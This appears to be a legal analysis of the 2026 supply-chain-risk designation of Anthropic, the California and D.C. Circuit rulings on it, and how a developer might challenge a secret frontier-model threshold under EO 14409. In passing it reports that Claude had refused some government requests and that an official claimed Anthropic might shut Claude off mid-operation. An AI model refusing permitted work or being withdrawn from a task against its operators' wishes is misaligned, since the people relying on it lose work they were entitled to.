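Congress has set tests for excluding suppliers that endanger the government's computer systems, though it has set none for releasing frontier models. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used two of these tests to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models without restrictions. A federal court in California struck down one designation in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September. Both cases bear on how judges might treat a dispute over EO 14409's secret threshold, although neither concerned that order.

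### From a contract dispute to a designation

The Pentagon had not identified any supply-chain risk in Anthropic before March 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It had cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

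On February 24, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, later found these threats inconsistent, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

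Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump posted on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that his department would designate the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. Agencies began cutting off Claude that day, although Trump had not put the instruction in an executive order. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on March 3.

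### Two definitions of supply-chain risk

Hegseth relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the Pentagon's national security systems, and on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which covers purchases across the government. In the table, these are the Pentagon statute and the procurement statute.

| | Pentagon statute (§ 3252) | Procurement statute (§ 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
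| What might they do? | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What must the secretary find in writing? | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Can the company respond first? | The statute does not require it | Yes, within 30 days, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |
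| Where can the company sue? | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |

Both statutes also require notice to Congress. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* points out that one dispute went to two courts because the statutes have different rules on where to sue.

Suppose a company sells the Pentagon mapping software and tells it that the software is programmed to hide the exact coordinates of hospitals. The Pentagon statute would be hard to apply because the company is not an adversary and has disclosed what the software does. Under the procurement statute, the outcome depends on whether hiding the coordinates "manipulates" the product. The company is a supply-chain risk if that word covers any deliberate change to what a product does, but not if it covers only hostile tampering.

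### The California ruling

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that the Pentagon statute's definition concerns covert acts and hacking, not a supplier's open position on contract terms. The Pentagon argued that a company so hostile in public might turn to sabotage. Even with "maximum deference", Lin found no articulable basis for that fear. She warned that if a lack of trust were enough, the statute would hardly limit the secretary.

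Her rulings on procedure would stand even if she had misread the definition. Hegseth had stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them. The department's regulations also require a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but the assessment came from Emil Michael, who was then negotiating the contract with Anthropic and is now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force.

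She also held that the designation was arbitrary, because the reasons given for it did not hold up. Michael wrote his four-page memorandum one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In a court declaration on March 17, he warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation. A week later he had dropped that claim, and Anthropic's evidence that it could not reach models already in the Pentagon's systems went unanswered.

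Lin based her free-speech ruling on the government's motive. Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which Lin treated as direct evidence of retaliation. On due process, she held that the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work without giving it notice or a chance to respond. She accepted that a real emergency could justify acting first, but found no evidence of one.

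Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had no power to issue his instruction. The company had mentioned procurement statutes only in passing, and Judge Lin held that it had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. The loss had little practical effect because she ordered relief against the agencies that carried out the instruction. She still allowed the Pentagon to stop buying Claude by lawful means.

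### The Washington ruling

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the procurement statute while the case was pending, without yet deciding whether the designation was lawful. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military purchasing during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

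On September 25, the court upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Under this reading, the mapping company would probably be a supply-chain risk too.

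The difference in wording supports Katsas. Congress wrote "any person" in the procurement statute and "an adversary" in the Pentagon statute, and a court should give that choice some effect. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific words before it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces limits on its product does not pose this kind of risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

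The majority also read the evidence more favorably to the government than Lin did. It relied on Anthropic's role in training Claude, the possibility of future updates, and earlier occasions when a model had refused government requests, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The firm notes that Anthropic had since resolved those refusals.

The majority also rejected the free-speech and due-process claims. According to Anthropic's petition for rehearing, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority held that any procedural shortfalls were harmless because hearing from the company first would not have changed Hegseth's mind. Lin had reached the opposite conclusion, relying partly on the D.C. Circuit's August decision about Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had put on a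 public list of Chinese military companies. In that case, the court refused to presume that a chance to respond would have made no difference.

The two rulings therefore conflict less on the definition of a supply-chain risk than on retaliation and notice. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, which is easy to accept on the definition because the statutes use different words. But the judges disagreed about retaliation and notice even though both cases involved the same dispute and much of the same conduct.

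The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes the best argument for the government. The think tank, which supported the Pentagon in the Washington case, says a supplier can't become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". That is a strong reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which neither court prevented, but a weaker reason to bar other companies from using Claude in their work for the department.

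Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, if necessary with all its judges. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No decision had been publicly reported by early December. In the meantime, the Pentagon may remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

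### Arguments against an undefined test

Anthropic could argue about definitions, but a developer facing a test with no definition would have to rely more on general legal doctrines, each with its own leading case.

*Youngstown*, the 1952 steel-mill case, supports the argument that the president lacks the power he is using. The argument is strongest when an order compels private companies without support from a statute. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a dispute over closing a naval shipyard, by holding that a president's misapplying a statute does not by itself violate the Constitution. This distinction defeated Anthropic's claim in California.

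Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled against an agency that had dropped a requirement for automatic seatbelts or airbags without properly considering an airbags-only rule. An agency must consider the important parts of a problem and give reasons that fit the evidence. It must do this even when applying a vague test, though it then has more reasons it can rely on.

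Due process supports two arguments, one about procedure and one about vagueness. On procedure, judges applying *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) weigh what a person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest in acting without them. On vagueness, the Supreme Court in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012) set aside indecency findings against two broadcasters because the FCC had not given fair notice that a single expletive or a moment of nudity could break its rules. A vagueness argument requires a rule that forbids or penalizes something, because the doctrine is meant to let people know how to stay within the law.

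A challenger can also argue that Congress gave away too much of its lawmaking power. In *Schechter Poultry* (1935), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the president approve codes of "fair competition" for whole industries with almost no guidance. Congress must supply an "intelligible principle", but the Court has accepted principles as loose as "the public interest", and it rejected a similar challenge in 2025. In California, Anthropic did not raise vagueness or excessive delegation as a separate claim.

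### Obstacles to a challenge

The Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the president, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that he is not an "agency". Massachusetts had sued after losing a House seat because of how the census counted federal employees overseas. The Court also held that the commerce secretary's census report was not a final decision, because the president could still change it. A president could therefore make a decision harder to challenge by reserving the last step for himself. In the California case, Anthropic took the usual approach of suing the agencies that had acted on Trump's instructions, not Trump himself. Lin ruled against those that had issued final orders, such as the Treasury and State Departments, but not against NASA and others that had taken only interim steps.

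Some statutes give judges no standard for reviewing an official's decision. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a statute let the CIA director dismiss an employee whenever he considered it "necessary or advisable in the interests of the United States". The Supreme Court held that judges could not review his reasons under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the employee could still argue that the dismissal violated the Constitution. The statutes used against Anthropic, by contrast, require specific findings, so judges could check those findings.

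Courts also defer on national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court gave weight to the government's judgment about how aid helps terrorist groups, but insisted that judges decide what the First Amendment means. Lin quoted this case but ruled against the government. The D.C. Circuit panel seemed much less willing to question the Pentagon's judgment. At the May hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao, who joined his opinion, asked whether the court could question it at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

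Voluntary programs raise a further problem, because a company that sues must show that the government has injured it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists had spent money to avoid surveillance they feared. The Supreme Court held that they could not sue, because the surveillance was speculative and they had chosen to spend the money. But a government request can be coercive even if no law requires anyone to follow it. The Court found coercion in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), where a Rhode Island commission "advised" distributors to stop selling certain books and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers then visited to see what they had done.

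### A developer that disputes its designation

Suppose in January 2027 a developer called Lapwing asks whether its model Siskin is a covered frontier model under EO 14409. The NSA director says it is, without giving a score or a reason. Lapwing thinks Siskin is only mediocre at hacking, and sues.

A challenge to the designation would probably fail before a judge considered Siskin's hacking ability. Lapwing requested the designation and can still release the model, so an injury would be hard to show. The Administrative Procedure Act also generally requires a final action with legal consequences, and under the order a designation leads only to an invitation to share the model. *Franklin* would not block the challenge, because the NSA is an agency and its director makes the decision.

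If a judge did consider the merits, Lapwing's best argument would be that the director gave no reasons. The judge could read the classified test results in private. The government would reply that no statute defines a covered frontier model, that "advanced cyber capabilities" gives a court no standard to apply, and that the order itself disclaims enforceable rights. Judges could disagree about that reply because, although "advanced" is vague, "cyber" is clear enough to rule out a designation based on Siskin's skill in chemistry.

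The constitutional arguments would be even weaker. *Youngstown* would not help Lapwing, because Trump has only told his own officials to test models and offer terms. A vagueness argument would fail because the order does not forbid Lapwing to do anything, and a delegation argument would fail because Congress delegated nothing. Lapwing could hardly claim damage to its reputation either, since the designation is not public and means, in effect, that its model is very capable.

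Lapwing would have a stronger case if another agency attached a consequence to the label, for example if the Pentagon barred its contractors from using Siskin after Lapwing refused to share the model. Lapwing could then point to lost sales and would have a final decision to challenge. Its claim that it was owed notice would be fairly strong, because the D.C. Circuit held in the Hesai case that due process applies when a company loses the right to be considered for government contracts and is also given a damaging public label.

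The Pentagon would also need a statute. If it used the procurement statute, it would have to argue that Lapwing might manipulate Siskin. Declining to hand over an unreleased model does not change what the model does, so the designation would probably fail even under Katsas's reading. But nearly every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If Siskin refuses to write attack software, the Pentagon could cite that refusal and rely on the September ruling. Lapwing would then win only if Henderson's reading prevailed or a judge thought the Pentagon had ignored the less intrusive options.

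If the Commerce Department instead restricted Siskin by letter, as it did with Fable 5, Lapwing would get only the narrower court review that applies to export controls. If the government made it a crime to release a covered model without permission, the secret threshold would face a serious vagueness challenge. Officials could weaken that challenge by telling each developer in advance that its model was covered, because Lapwing could not then claim it had no warning.

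Lawyers disagree most about cases between a bare label and a formal ban. Suppose an official calls Lapwing, asks it to delay Siskin by a month, and mentions Lapwing's pending Pentagon contract. Lawyers who focus on the order's text would say that Lapwing was free to refuse and that any delay was its own choice, as in *Clapper*. Others would cite *Bantam Books* and the pressure on OpenAI in June. Lapwing's chances in court would depend on proof of a threat, such as an email linking the contract to the delay. A record of the request alone would probably not be enough.

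Evidence of retaliation could help Lapwing more than any argument about the definition of a covered model. If Lapwing had criticized the framework in a newspaper and an official cited the article as a reason for canceling the contract, a judge could rule for Lapwing without deciding how well Siskin can hack. Lapwing would still have to show that the government canceled the contract because of the criticism. In a 2026 case about another executive order, the appeals court that covers California held that hostile remarks in accompanying talking points were not enough, because the president would have issued the order anyway.

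The remedy depends on which argument succeeds. In the Hesai case, the D.C. Circuit found only procedural errors, so it sent the designation back to the Pentagon but left it in force. Lin canceled Anthropic's designation under the Pentagon statute because she found substantive violations as well as procedural ones. If Lapwing won only on its notice argument, it might remain designated while officials heard its objections and reached the same decision.
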